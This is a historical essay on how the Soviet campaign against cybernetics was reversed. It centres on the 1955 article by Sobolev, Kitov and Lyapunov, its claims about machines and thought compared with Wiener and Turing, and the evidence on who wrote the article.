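# Historians on Sergei Sobolev's influence in the Soviet debates over machine intelligence

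## The Soviet campaign against cybernetics and the three authors who answered it

In the summer of 1955, the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov and the military engineer Anatoly Kitov published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"), the leading philosophy journal of the Soviet Union. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named and described in a 1948 book. Soviet writers had attacked the field as a pseudoscience since 1950, and *Voprosy filosofii* itself had printed one of the best-known attacks in 1953. By 1961, the Communist Party's programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help to build communism.

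Two historians have written most about this reversal in English. Slava Gerovitch, in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), describes Soviet cybernetics as a social movement to reform science and society. Benjamin Peters, in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (2012), builds on Gerovitch's research and stresses how ordinary the episode was by Soviet standards. Sobolev's part in the reversal is a narrower question and harder to answer, because a scientist can write an argument, lend his name to someone else's, or change what colleagues believe, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

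### What Wiener claimed and what Soviet critics objected to

Wiener's central idea was feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Engineers call this negative feedback because the correction opposes the error. Wiener and other cyberneticians had encountered such devices in wartime military research, and they proposed that the same mechanism regulates living bodies and societies.

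Cyberneticians also compared the brain with the digital computer. A neuron either fires or does not, and a relay in a computer is either on or off. *The Thinking Machine*, the January 1950 cover story of the American magazine Time, explained to lay readers what such simple parts can do. In binary arithmetic the number 14 becomes 1110, and mathematicians can break down any information, even whole languages, into strings of yes and no. If nerves also work by yes-or-no signals, then thinking may be a kind of calculation and human memory a kind of storage. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, notes that cyberneticians saw a likeness in both the structure and the function of the parts.

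Soviet critics judged cybernetics by dialectical materialism, the official philosophy of science, which held that everything real is a form of matter but that living things and societies have qualities of their own that mechanics cannot explain. The critics called cybernetics "mechanistic" because it seemed to reduce life and society to mechanical processes. They called it "idealistic" because it treated information as non-material and replaced reality with mathematical formulae. They also called it "reactionary" because, they said, capitalists would use obedient machines to replace class-conscious workers. Some added "imperialistic" because the American military wanted automatic weapons.

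The first two charges conflict, since one blames Wiener for seeing only mechanism and the other for departing from matter altogether. Critics seldom worried about this. They based the charge of idealism on Wiener's passing remark that information is information, not matter or energy, which they exaggerated into the claim that information has nothing to do with matter.

### The attacks of 1950–54

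The campaign began in May 1950, when Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, published "Mark III, a Calculator", a mocking piece about the Harvard computer that *Time* had drawn on its cover in military uniform. Soviet journalists had a quota of anti-American propaganda to fill. Agapov ridiculed the capitalist's "sweet dream" of replacing workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight, with robots, and laughed at American businessmen for wanting computers to process economic information. In *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Nautilus, 2015), Gerovitch concludes that Agapov had not read Wiener and took everything he knew about cybernetics from that one issue of *Time*, perhaps mostly from its cover.

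Other writers took Agapov's article as a signal from the authorities. Soviet research libraries withdrew Wiener's book from general circulation, so later critics could not easily check what they were criticising. The psychologist Mikhail Iaroshevskii, who wrote two of the next attacks, drew largely on Agapov. Wiener had warned that computers would devalue the human brain as the industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, and he meant this as a criticism of a society built on buying and selling. Iaroshevskii presented it as the first step towards exterminating a large part of humanity. In 1952 the *Literary Gazette* ran "Cybernetics—a 'Science' of Obscurantists", and other publications followed with similar titles.

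A more substantial attack, *Кому служит кибернетика* ("Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?"), appeared in *Voprosy filosofii* in 1953, signed "Materialist". Its author had read more widely than Agapov, and quoted Wiener's definition of the field along with several British and American writers. Materialist also had much praise for computers, writing that they finish in minutes or seconds what takes skilled mathematicians a week, make no mistakes, and are useful for designing bridges and tall buildings and for economic and statistical work.

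"Materialist" objected to likening the brain to a calculator. The London professor John Young had described the brain as a giant computer with 15 billion cells, compared with 23,000 valves in the largest existing machine. "Materialist" thought the two differed in kind, whatever their size, because a machine regulates itself only through parts that people have made and only as people have set it. The author traced the analogy to La Mettrie, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who compared man to a machine. "Materialist" considered La Mettrie's version progressive for its time because it removed divine forces from the body, but argued that anyone repeating it two hundred years later was ignoring the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov. Pavlov had explained the brain's work through reflexes and treated human speech as a second system of signals that makes abstract thought possible.

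"Materialist" offered an argument as well as abuse. He complained that cyberneticians left consciousness out of their account because nobody could attribute it to a machine, and cited the French physicist Louis de Broglie, who had reasoned that without consciousness like ours, a machine's operations are not the same as our thinking. A philosopher with no stake in the Cold War could hold that view. The appeal to Pavlov is weaker, because defenders of cybernetics could claim him too. "Materialist" described brain activity as strictly determined by outside influences, which is close to describing a mechanism, and Peters points out that Pavlov's own model for the conditioned reflex was a telephone switchboard.

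The insult to cybernetics that people remembered longest appeared in 1954, when the fourth edition of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* called it a "reactionary pseudoscience" meant to turn workers into an extension of the machine. In *К истории кибернетики в СССР* (2021), a short revisionist history from the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, Alexander Krushanov reads the entry as using the same vocabulary that Trofim Lysenko had used against genetics in 1948. He remarks that in those years such words could serve as a denunciation to the Party and the security services.

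In Gerovitch's account, the campaign against cybernetics needed no one to direct it. Critics echoed one another, repeating old accusations and making up new ones, and the result looked like policy. Peters adds that there is no direct evidence of Stalin's involvement and that Stalin seems to have known little or nothing about cybernetics, though Peters supposes that he disliked it as he disliked other "pseudosciences" from the capitalist world. The lack of evidence carries some weight because historians do have such evidence for genetics, where Stalin personally edited Lysenko's address. Peters also cites the information theorist Ilia Novik, who recalled that the philosophers berated cybernetics with "indifference and even fatigue". By then, Soviet authors had already condemned Mendelian genetics, structural linguistics and Linus Pauling's theory of chemical resonance. Shilov (2014), in *Reefs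 of Myths*, attributes such campaigns more generally to Soviet ideology's claim to exclusivity in the world of ideas.

Krushanov goes further and doubts that Soviet philosophers ran a campaign at all. Krushanov argues that after Stalin died in March 1953, the contenders for power were busy with one another, and nobody was in a position to give the order that a disciplined Party apparatus would have needed to open a national campaign. Krushanov suspects that the "Materialist" article was the idea of the journal's new chief editor, who needed something to mark his arrival. This is plausible for 1953, but it does not explain the attacks of 1950 to 1952, which appeared while Stalin was alive. It also assumes that a campaign requires an order, which Gerovitch's account does not.

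### Computers without cybernetics

While the press mocked thinking machines, the Soviet government was paying for computers. A secret decree of January 1950 started two rival projects to build large high-speed machines, and designers of nuclear weapons, missiles and anti-missile defences were waiting for both. That September Mikhail Lavrent'ev, director of the Moscow institute responsible for one of the machines, told his staff that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American computing and that they had five years to catch up. In December 1952 a leader of the institute's Party organisation told the staff that they must weed idealism out of science.

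Gerovitch sums up the two demands as the slogans "Overtake and Surpass!" and "Criticize and Destroy!" Engineers had to learn from Western work to satisfy the first, but doing so risked an accusation of "kowtowing" to the West. Those who ignored Western work could be suspected of holding Soviet science back.

Scientists got around this problem with a method Gerovitch calls de-ideologization. They split a Western theory into a neutral core of facts and techniques and a philosophical shell, then kept the core and joined in denouncing the shell. The mathematician Aleksandr Aleksandrov set out the method in a popular science magazine in 1951 and 1952. He condemned two Western philosophies of mathematics as idealism but, in the same series, urged Soviet colleagues to keep developing formal logic, on which both Soviet and Western mathematics depended. Physicists at the Academy of Sciences had treated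 quantum mechanics in much the same way, defending its mathematics while keeping their distance from the Copenhagen interpretation. The boundary between core and shell was open to dispute and depended on who drew it.

Soviet computing specialists treated cybernetics as ideology that could be separated from the technology. Sergei Lebedev, who had just built the first Soviet stored-program computer, and Mstislav Keldysh, a mathematician working for the weapons programmes, wrote a secret report on the state of the field in 1952. They noted that the "bourgeois press" often compared computers with the human brain, and they called such claims "totally absurd". They also reported that the Soviet Union had three large digital computers under construction, while the United States had eleven in operation and ten more on the way, and they asked for urgent measures.

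Gerovitch reads Lebedev and Keldysh's remark as tactical, and they certainly had to satisfy officials, among others. But the report was secret and no newspaper critic was going to see it, so the two men may have meant what they wrote. Krushanov repeats a story that Lebedev's deputy wrote the hostile dictionary entry of 1954 and proposed that Lebedev sign it. If true, it would suggest that some computer builders sincerely disliked cybernetics, but the story is weak evidence because it comes from a source who wished to remain anonymous.

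The specialists also changed their vocabulary. They wrote "storage" for "memory", "data" for "information" and "tracking device" for "servomechanism". In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid even "logical operations", because logic was the philosophers' subject. When Claude Shannon's paper "Mathematical Theory of Communication" came out in Russian, its editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and added a preface that attacked Wiener and praised the theory. One Soviet scientist openly explained that replacing "memory" with "storage" kept people from drawing Wiener's analogies, but the words "would still have the same meaning". These substitutions worked well for getting past the censor. Most Western books on computing reached Soviet readers in translation within two years, while Wiener's *Cybernetics* took ten.

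Soviet institutions accepted the computer in a narrow role, as a giant calculator for mathematical physics, and specialists played down its uses in biology, sociology and economics. In 1954, the engineers Mikhail Kartsev and Nikolai Matiukhin argued for wider applications at a Moscow laboratory where a copy of Wiener's book had circulated, and Matiukhin named economic planning in particular. Both went on to design computers for national defence.

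Ideology was only part of the reason. The weapons programmes also used up nearly all the machine time. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked at the Academy's computation centre in the mid-1950s, remembered nuclear scientists using the machine by day and rocket designers by night, with "maybe five minutes" left for the Institute of Theoretical Astronomy. Gerovitch considers secrecy an even more effective barrier than the quarrel over cybernetics. "Materialist" had approved of computers for economic and statistical calculation, so in this respect Soviet scientists got less in practice than the printed doctrine allowed.

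### Kitov, Lyapunov and Sobolev

The same secrecy kept Wiener's book available to a few readers with the right clearance. Anatoly Kitov, a colonel engineer and the youngest of the three authors, found a copy in 1952 in the secret library of a Moscow design bureau, where he had gone to study possible military uses of computers. He decided that cybernetics was "a serious, important science" and told his former teacher about it.

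That teacher was Aleksei Lyapunov, a mathematician with wide interests in the natural sciences. He taught at a military artillery academy and at Moscow University. He later became known as "the father of Soviet cybernetics", and for more than ten years he held a discussion circle on the subject at home.

Sergei Sobolev had by far the highest standing of the three. He became the youngest full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1939 and was in charge of the mathematical calculations for Soviet nuclear weapons. Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that Sobolev was already pressing for new computers during the campaign, but that alone is little indication of his opinion of cybernetics, since its fiercest critics also favoured computers.

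Historians mostly write about Sobolev in passing, as one figure in a larger movement. The chapter and section headings in Gerovitch's 2002 book name Wiener and the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, but not Sobolev. Peters covers the three authors in one section, with Kitov first. Readers have to piece together Sobolev's own contribution from these historians' accounts of the 1955 article, the weapons programme and the public debates that followed.

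## What the 1955 article said about machines and thought, beside Wiener and Turing

In "The Main Features of Cybernetics", Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov defended the use of machines to model human thinking but denied that a machine would ever equal a brain, sometimes making both points in the same paragraph. The article is thirteen pages long and appeared in *Voprosy filosofii*. Its three parts cover the general importance of cybernetics, computers and the nervous system, and applications, and a closing passage discusses Wiener and his Soviet critics. Flores (2022) published a full English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics*. A shortened Czech version, *Základní rysy kybernetiky* by Sobolev, Kitov and Ljapunov (1956), helps where the English is doubtful.

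### Information and control

The 1955 article divides cybernetics into three branches. Information theory uses statistical methods to study how systems process and send messages. The theory of fast electronic computers treats their work as "self-organizing logical processes, similar to human thought processes". The theory of automatic control deals mainly with feedback, and covers the nervous system and sense organs of living things as well as machines.

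Peters (2008), in *Betrothal and Betrayal*, counts six uses of the word "theory" in this definition and borrows Gerovitch's comparison of its vocabulary with Wiener's. Wiener's "feedback mechanism" became "the theory of feedback", and cybernetic models of human thinking became "the theory of self-organizing logical processes". Peters explains that theory was central to the Soviet idea of scientific truth, so the new wording gave cybernetics a higher rank. It also made the most disputed part of the subject sound like a branch of mathematics.

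The 1955 article uses Claude Shannon's measure of information. If a message is one of *n* equally likely possibilities, it carries log₂ *n* units, so a choice among eight possibilities carries three units, or three yes-or-no answers. If the possibilities have different probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the measure becomes *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ. This is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The article compares information with energy, a concept that had let physicists treat all natural phenomena from one point of view and discard phlogiston and perpetual motion. A quantity that engineers could calculate was a good reply for readers who had heard that information was an idealist fancy.

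In the 1955 article, control means that a small amount of energy carrying information directs a much larger amount, as when a telephone call stops a factory. The rules for converting feedback into instructions range from a linear rule in the simplest controllers to "the most complex laws of human thought". The authors therefore class thinking as a kind of information processing well before they discuss the limits of machines.

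### From binary digits to neurons

The 1955 article's main argument starts with arithmetic. In binary notation, 25 is written 11001, because it equals 16 + 8 + 1. To add or multiply such numbers, a machine has to find each digit of the result, which is 0 or 1 and depends only on other digits that are 0 or 1. When the machine adds two single digits, for example, it writes 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and carries 1 if both are. A long calculation is therefore a series of such yes-or-no choices.

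Any choice of this kind, however complicated, is a combination of multiplication and a special addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. The Moscow logician Ivan Zhegalkin had shown in 1927 that all of elementary logic can take this form, as Tatarchenko, Yermakova and De Mol note in *Russian Logics and the Culture of Impossible* (2021). An engineer who can build one circuit for each operation can therefore build any logical machine. The 1955 article adds that "logical" addition, in which 1 + 1 = 1, would do equally well. This is a slip, because "and" and "or" cannot be combined to produce "not". It appears in both translations but does not affect the argument.

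Such a machine consists entirely of relays, the article's term for any two-position part, mechanical, electrical or electronic. At each stage, the earlier positions of other relays determine whether a relay is on or off.

They say that neurons work in a similar way. Once a neuron fires, it goes through much the same stages however strong the stimulus was, and then cannot fire again for a short time. It fires when enough neighbouring neurons have sent it impulses within a very brief interval, though some connections hold it back. They admit that this picture is very simplified, but still conclude that the firing of a neuron resembles the elementary step of a computer, which can select only one of two options.

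Most of this comes from Wiener. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, he had called the all-or-none firing of neurons "precisely analogous" to the choice of a binary digit, and he described Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's work on the logic of nerve networks. The 1955 article adds a fuller account of the computer.

The mathematics is sound for relays. The case for applying it to the brain is weaker, because neurons and relays could both have two states and still function differently. If neurons matter to thought in some other way, such as through their chemistry, a network of relays would leave that out. The case for machine thought does not really depend on the comparison with neurons, because some thinking follows formal rules, and the article's argument about arithmetic and logic already shows that a machine can carry out such rules.

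Their account of programs is more useful for the comparison. A computer can change the course of a calculation according to the results so far. It also stores its program as numbers, in the same memory as its data, so it can calculate with its own commands and alter them. The authors conclude that a machine can judge a result by given criteria and "work out for itself a program of further work", starting from a few general principles.

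They also describe a machine with something like a conditioned reflex. A programmer sets it to respond to a signal, and the response becomes more reliable the more often the signal comes. After a long time without the signal, the machine "may forget the response". They find a "quite primitive semblance of a language" in the machine's commands, memory addresses and jumps from one part of a program to another.

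Both examples, the reflex and the "language", are replies to "Materialist", who had used Pavlov's work on reflexes and speech against the comparison. The reflex is the better reply because a programmer could build one and a physiologist could compare it with an animal's. The "language" is weaker because it is a set of codes for operating the machine, and its symbols refer to nothing outside the machine.

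The 1955 article also says that such models would be useful in physiology. Until then, it says, physiologists could only observe the brain at work, but now they could experiment on models of it, which would extend Pavlov's method. It mentions a device that converts print into tones for the blind, whose circuit turned out to resemble connections in the visual part of the brain. The article gives no source, but Wiener tells the same story in more detail. McCulloch had designed the device, and when the anatomist Gerhardt von Bonin saw a diagram of it, he asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex. McCulloch and Pitts then used the idea to develop a theory of the visual cortex. Here the man–machine analogy suggested hypotheses about the brain, which is a more modest use than proving that brains are computers.

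Tatarchenko and colleagues write that the public change of 1955 did not come only from removing comparisons between humans and machines. The 1955 article kept nearly all of these comparisons but restricted the conclusions a reader could draw from them.

### The limits, and the word "never"

In Flores's translation, the restriction is that machines "do not and certainly never will replace the human brain". The authors explain that an excavator does not replace hands, and cars and aeroplanes do not replace legs. They see computers as tools that free the brain from monotonous work such as calculation, formal proof and scheduling trains.

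They give several reasons, beginning with creativity. They argue that the brain has so many cells and connections that its forms of creative and abstract thought are inexhaustible, and they cite Pavlov's remark that a person uses hardly half of these connections in a lifetime. This argument about quantity explains why the computers of 1955 fell short, but not why a machine with many more parts would have to fall short too. Dialectical materialists taught that enough change in quantity brings a change in quality, and the authors do not explain why this should happen in brains and not in machines.

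The 1955 article describes the brain's capacity for endless self-development as its main distinguishing feature, one that will "never be fully realized in a machine". Yet just before this, the article describes programs that alter themselves and work out their own next steps. The word "fully" implies that a machine may develop to some extent, but the article gives no argument about where that development would have to stop.

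They also say that the number of neurons in each region of the brain, and the links between them, vary partly by chance, while computers "nowadays" cannot have any randomness in their connections, parts or operation. This claim is only about the machines of the day, and it is not quite correct even for them. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing had already discussed computers with a random element, which follow an instruction equivalent to throwing a die. The article also does not explain why chance connections should help anyone to think.

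Their point about damage fairly describes early computers. A brain keeps working when single cells fail, whereas one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can stop a machine. But this concerns reliability, which engineers can improve with spare parts and checks. It also seems inconsistent with their praise, a little earlier, for the machine's infallibility.

The dependence on a human program is a more serious reason, because better components would not remove it. The authors say that a mathematician must write the program in advance, and that any "thinking" ability of the machine comes from information a person has put in. However, their list of applications of cybernetics includes the writing of programs by machines. A person would still have to write the first program, but the authors do not discuss whether that makes everything the machine does afterwards the person's own work.

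None of these reasons justifies the word "never", and the article's own forecast makes it harder to defend. The article says that computers have "boundless prospects for development" and will carry out more and more complex human thought processes, then immediately calls the equivalence of brain and machine "unthinkable". The two statements are compatible if human thought processes are endless, since machines could then keep taking them over without ever finishing. But the article also limits machines to the simplest forms of thinking, without any element of creativity, which is hard to reconcile with a forecast of ever greater complexity.

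These limits protected Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov from the charge of being "mechanistic", but the three may well have believed what they wrote about creativity. Tatarchenko and colleagues describe two similar views that are some evidence for this. The mathematician Andrei Markov, in a technical book on algorithms published in 1954, insisted that machines could help people with mathematical research but would never replace them. In the 1920s the logician Ivan Orlov had argued that machines should take over menial reasoning to leave people more time for creative work. Tatarchenko and colleagues trace this way of thinking to traditions older than the Soviet state. Markov's limit has not held, since by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that had been open for decades.

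### Wiener as a critic of capitalism

The 1955 article quotes only Wiener directly, although it also cites Shannon and a few others. It quotes his remark that information is neither matter nor energy, which critics had used to call him an idealist, and his next sentence, that no materialism can survive today without admitting this. Peters calls the passage a political mandate for Soviet cybernetics, since it could now be read to mean that a modern materialist had to accept information.

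The 1955 article changed Wiener's remark in small ways. Wiener began by denying that a mechanical brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile, a claim he attributed to earlier materialists. Both the English and the Czech translations of the article leave out the materialists and say only that people used to write this. The authors then explain that Wiener meant that a machine's ability to "think" depends on the program a human gives it. Wiener was making a point about the nature of information, but their explanation turns it into support for their own view of machines as tools.

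They treated Wiener's remarks on automation more freely. They complained that the Soviet press had wrongly accused him of wanting to replace workers with machines. In their summary, Wiener holds that machines can bring harm in a capitalist society, where money measures everything. He warns, in their account, that automation in the "chaotic capitalist market" will make people of average intelligence superfluous and condemn them to extinction, and his solution is a society that values human life in itself.

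Much of this is in Wiener. He wrote that no labourer with a pick could live on wages low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and he expected computers to undercut people who make simple, routine decisions in the same way. The average person would then have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Reaching a society based on other values would take "a good deal of planning and a good deal of struggle".

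Wiener did not write that such people would die out. The three authors seem to have kept Iaroshevskii's exaggeration about extermination but reversed its purpose, presenting Wiener as warning against it. They also made him sound more certain than he was. Wiener saw "unbounded possibilities for good and for evil" in automation, and said he did not know whether it would be good for people to be rid of menial work.

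The article treats the excavator as a harmless tool that cannot replace hands, while in Wiener's book a very similar machine puts the labourer out of work. Both are correct, because a machine can take someone's job without being that person's equal. The authors' argument that computers cannot equal the brain did not answer Wiener's worry about wages. To answer it, they relied on the claim that automation under socialism makes work easier and more productive.

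The 1955 article leaves out Wiener's fears about power. He wrote that power always gathers in the hands of the most unscrupulous, and that he had only "a very slight hope" that the good from cybernetics would outweigh the harm. A Soviet reader could have applied this to the Soviet Union. The article also criticises Wiener for offering no way out of capitalism's contradictions and for not recognising social revolution. He had in fact taken his concerns to American trade union leaders, and found them sympathetic but unprepared for such large questions.

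The authors were more accurate on social science. They reported Wiener's view that stable periods in society are too short for reliable statistics, and he did warn against combining statistics on the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process. But he also described society as an organisation held together by communication, in which feedback plays an important part. The authors left this out, which made it easier to deny that Wiener wanted to extend cybernetics to history.

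Peters quotes the historian David Holloway, who observed that the hostile picture of capitalism, once used to attack cybernetics, was now used to defend it. The closing passage supports this. But Peters misreads one detail when he says Wiener feared that "mechanical robots" would replace ordinary workers. According to the article, reactionary journalists spread that idea on the orders of capitalists, to make workers feel inferior.

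Few readers could have compared the summary with the original. The article cites the American edition of 1948, and Pospelov and Fet (1998) date the Russian edition of *Cybernetics* to 1958. *Kibernetika da Sazogadoeba* (Wiener, 1961), the Georgian edition of Wiener's more popular book on cybernetics and society, also gives 1958 as the year that book first appeared in Russian. For three years after the article, most Soviet readers still knew Wiener through other people's accounts, though these were now friendly rather than hostile.

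### Turing's parallel case

The article never mentions Turing, whose best-known paper on machine intelligence had appeared five years earlier. Its authors could have seen his name in Wiener's book, which praises his work on the logic of machines, but nothing in the article shows that they had read the paper. Turing too wrote for philosophers, in the British journal *Mind*. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an introduction to the paper by Jack Copeland, thought Turing meant it less as deep philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take computers seriously.

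In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

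The game tests only what a player can do in written conversation. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for failing in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. By this standard, two of the 1955 article's reasons are irrelevant, since neither partly random wiring nor tolerance of damage would show in the answers. Turing also put less weight on the likeness between nerves and circuits. Charles Babbage had designed a computer out of wheels and cards in the nineteenth century, so Turing reasoned that electricity could not be essential and advised looking for similarities in mathematical function instead. His case rested on universality, meaning that one digital computer, with enough memory and speed and a suitable program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states.

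The closest parallel to the Soviet article is Turing's discussion of Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Babbage's machine had no pretension to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The Soviet article made much the same point when it traced a machine's abilities to the program people had written for it. Turing replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of instructions at once. He also asked who could be sure that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teachers. His argument doesn't prove that machines can create, but it shows that being instructed is not enough to rule out creativity, since people are instructed too.

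At the end of the paper, Turing proposed building a learning machine. Programmers would write a simple program like a child's mind, rather than imitate an adult's, and then educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often not know quite what was going on inside it. The Soviet authors' machine with a conditioned reflex and their programs that alter themselves resemble this idea on a small scale. But they also described a permanent limit on machines, while Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view.

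Turing's paper came out in Russian in 1960, as *Can Machines Think?*, with a preface by the Moscow logician Sofia Yanovskaya. The 1955 article thanks her, among others, for comments, so she had discussed the authors' ideas with them or seen their work. They may therefore have heard of Turing's argument, but the acknowledgment is not evidence that they had.

Yanovskaya disagrees with Turing in her preface. Tatarchenko and colleagues quote her argument that knowledge is a process and that any list of the laws of thought is incomplete. A machine working from such a list could imitate human behaviour, and nobody could say in advance how far, but it would not follow that an ideal machine could contain all the laws of human thinking, fixed once and for all. Her argument allows machines to improve without limit and still not be equivalent to human thought. It would have helped the 1955 article,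 which asserted this without explaining it. Her argument is less effective against Turing, because his learning machine would not start with a complete list either and would change some of its rules as it learned.

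## How much of the article was Sobolev's: authorship and authority

Kitov probably wrote the first draft of the 1955 article, and Lyapunov helped to finish it. Sobolev joined once a draft existed, mainly to give it authority. Peters accepts this order of events but adds that nobody knows exactly how much Sobolev contributed to the text. Most of the story comes from Kitov, who told it more than forty years later, when both his co-authors were dead.

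### Kitov's account

Kitov gave his version in November 1996, at the age of 76, in an interview with the computing newspaper *Komp'iuterra*, which Valery Shilov and Vladimir Kitov reprinted in a 2021 volume about him. Kitov said that when he told Lyapunov about Wiener's book, Lyapunov supported him and advised him to write an article explaining cybernetics. Kitov wrote it in the secret library where he had found the book. Lyapunov then suggested bringing in Sobolev, who was influential among scientists and had worked on the atomic bomb. He and Kitov drove to Sobolev's dacha at Zvenigorod, west of Moscow, where Sobolev studied the article and agreed to sign it as a co-author.

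Kitov and Lyapunov next went to *Voprosy filosofii*. Kitov remembered with some surprise that the editors hardly argued and asked only that the Party's Central Committee approve the article. Some bright young officials in the committee's science department agreed that the official attitude to cybernetics had to change, but said it could not change overnight and that some public talks should come first. Kitov and Lyapunov spent a year giving talks, and the Central Committee then approved the article.

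Peters suggests two reasons why the editors were so willing, and Kitov's account is consistent with both. They may have expected the Party to refuse, which would have spared them from refusing the article themselves, or they may have wanted a real debate.

Peters places the visit to the journal in 1952, but Kitov did not date it in the interview, and 1952 seems too early. Stalin was still alive then, and the same journal printed the "Materialist" article the following year. A visit after Stalin's death in March 1953 would fit better with the officials' answer and with a single year of talks. The date affects how we judge Sobolev, because signing a defence of cybernetics would have been much riskier under Stalin than in 1954.

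Other writers repeat Kitov's account with small changes. One is Yury Revich, in a short biography of Kitov that Flores published with the translation of the article. Revich writes that Kitov read Wiener in 1951, but Kitov himself gave the year as 1952. Revich also writes that Kitov finished the article with Lyapunov's participation and that Sobolev came in "to increase its authority", but he does not name a source for this.

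In *Role of Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov in Development of Electronic Computers*, the mathematician Guriy Marchuk, a former president of the Academy of Sciences, calls Kitov only "one of the three authors". Marchuk praises the article and Kitov's later textbooks in this tribute, but does not discuss who drafted the article or why Sobolev signed it.

Several of these works come from people or institutions with a tie to Anatoly Kitov. *From Cybernetics and Automated Management Systems to Digital Economics* (Kitov, Muzychkin and Nedelkin, 2020) is a centenary biography written for the Plekhanov University in Moscow, where Anatoly Kitov taught until 1997. Vladimir Kitov co-wrote that biography and co-edited the 2021 volume, and his surname suggests a family tie.

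The editors of the 2021 volume say they want to restore "historical justice" to Kitov. They complain that relatives of famous scientists, among others, have replaced facts with myths. Their example is an essay by the son of Igor Poletaev, another pioneer of Soviet cybernetics, which named Poletaev as a co-author of Kitov's plan for a national computer network. This dispute concerns a 1959 project and does not bear directly on the 1955 article, but it shows that the editors had a reason to stress what Kitov did first and alone.

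The writer V. Tuchkov, a contributor to the volume, goes further than Kitov did. He says that Lyapunov and the radio engineer Admiral Aksel Berg repeatedly signed articles Kitov had written, to give them more weight with officials. If this were true of the 1955 article, Lyapunov's role would have been much the same as Sobolev's. But Kitov himself said that Lyapunov advised him to write the article, chose the third author and helped win over the journal. Kitov had no obvious reason to invent this, since it reduces his own credit.

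### Lyapunov's part

The rival account comes from Novosibirsk, the Siberian city where Lyapunov worked from the early 1960s until his death in 1973. Lyapunova and Fet, in *Aleksey Andreevich Lyapunov*, credit him with the decisive role in the struggle to get cybernetics recognized. This volume, too, has an editor who shares its subject's surname. Most of its documents date from 1961 to 1973, so they are better evidence of how colleagues saw Lyapunov in Siberia than of who wrote what in Moscow ten years earlier.

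Better evidence comes from 1954, when Lyapunov gave a talk at the Academy's Energy Institute in Moscow on using computers for logical purposes. At the same meeting, Kartsev and Matiukhin argued for wider uses of computers. Pospelov and Fet printed a record of the discussion in their 1998 collection, and Gerovitch draws on it. The record dates from the time of the meeting and shows Lyapunov defending part of the article's subject in front of engineers a year before publication.

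The subject of the talk also suggests which parts of the article may be his. Its argument that simple circuits can carry out any logical operation is close to the topic of the 1954 talk. The article's long description of computers and programs would have come easily to Kitov, who had written a dissertation on programming in 1952 and a forty-page article on the uses of computers in 1953. This is only a guess based on the two men's interests, since each knew the other's subject well.

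It is harder to find signs of Sobolev in the text. The article lists functional analysis, a field in which he was famous, among the mathematical tools of cybernetics, but any Moscow mathematician could have added it.

Later editors included the article in a 1980 collection of Lyapunov's works, which Krushanov cites, and in the 2021 volume, as part of Kitov's scientific legacy. The 2021 volume also contains three articles Kitov wrote with Berg and Lyapunov and one he wrote with Lyapunov alone. The 1955 article is the only one there with Sobolev's name. Kitov and Lyapunov were regular co-authors, and Sobolev seems to have joined them for this article.

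### The talks of 1953–55

The 1955 article opens with a note about how the three men prepared it. In Flores's translation, they took into account the discussion of talks that "the authors" had given at the Energy Institute, a seminar on machine mathematics at Moscow University, the university's biology department, the Steklov Mathematical Institute, and the institute where Lebedev built computers. The note also includes thanks to eight named people, including Poletaev.

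The note is strong evidence that the printed text differed from the draft Kitov wrote in the library. Some passages must in any case have been written after 1952, because they answer "Materialist". Kitov could therefore have written the first draft but not all of the final version. Lyapunov is the most likely person to have revised it with him, but Sobolev also had time to make changes.

Read literally, the note also means that Sobolev gave some of the talks, but no other source supports this. Kitov named only himself and Lyapunov as speakers. Revich adds unnamed "other scientists" and dates the tour of institutes from mid-1953 to 1955. In the note, "the authors" may simply be shorthand for two of the three.

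The fullest description of a talk is by Vladimir Korolyuk, who was a research student of Kolmogorov's at the time. In *Rehabilitation of Cybernetics*, he recalls a meeting of the Moscow Mathematical Society in spring 1954, in a packed hall at Moscow University. Kitov spoke first and moved from the uses of computers to the philosophy of cybernetics. Lyapunov then connected computers with mathematical logic and the theory of algorithms, and the mathematician Mikhail Shura-Bura spoke about programming. Korolyuk does not mention Sobolev.

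Korolyuk thought Kitov had won the argument by the end of the first talk, partly because of his uniform. "Who dare argue or contradict the man in military uniform", he asked. Kitov was then a lieutenant colonel, and that spring, when he was 33, the Ministry of Defence put him in temporary charge of its new computing centre. The army's support gave cybernetics some protection that did not depend on Sobolev.

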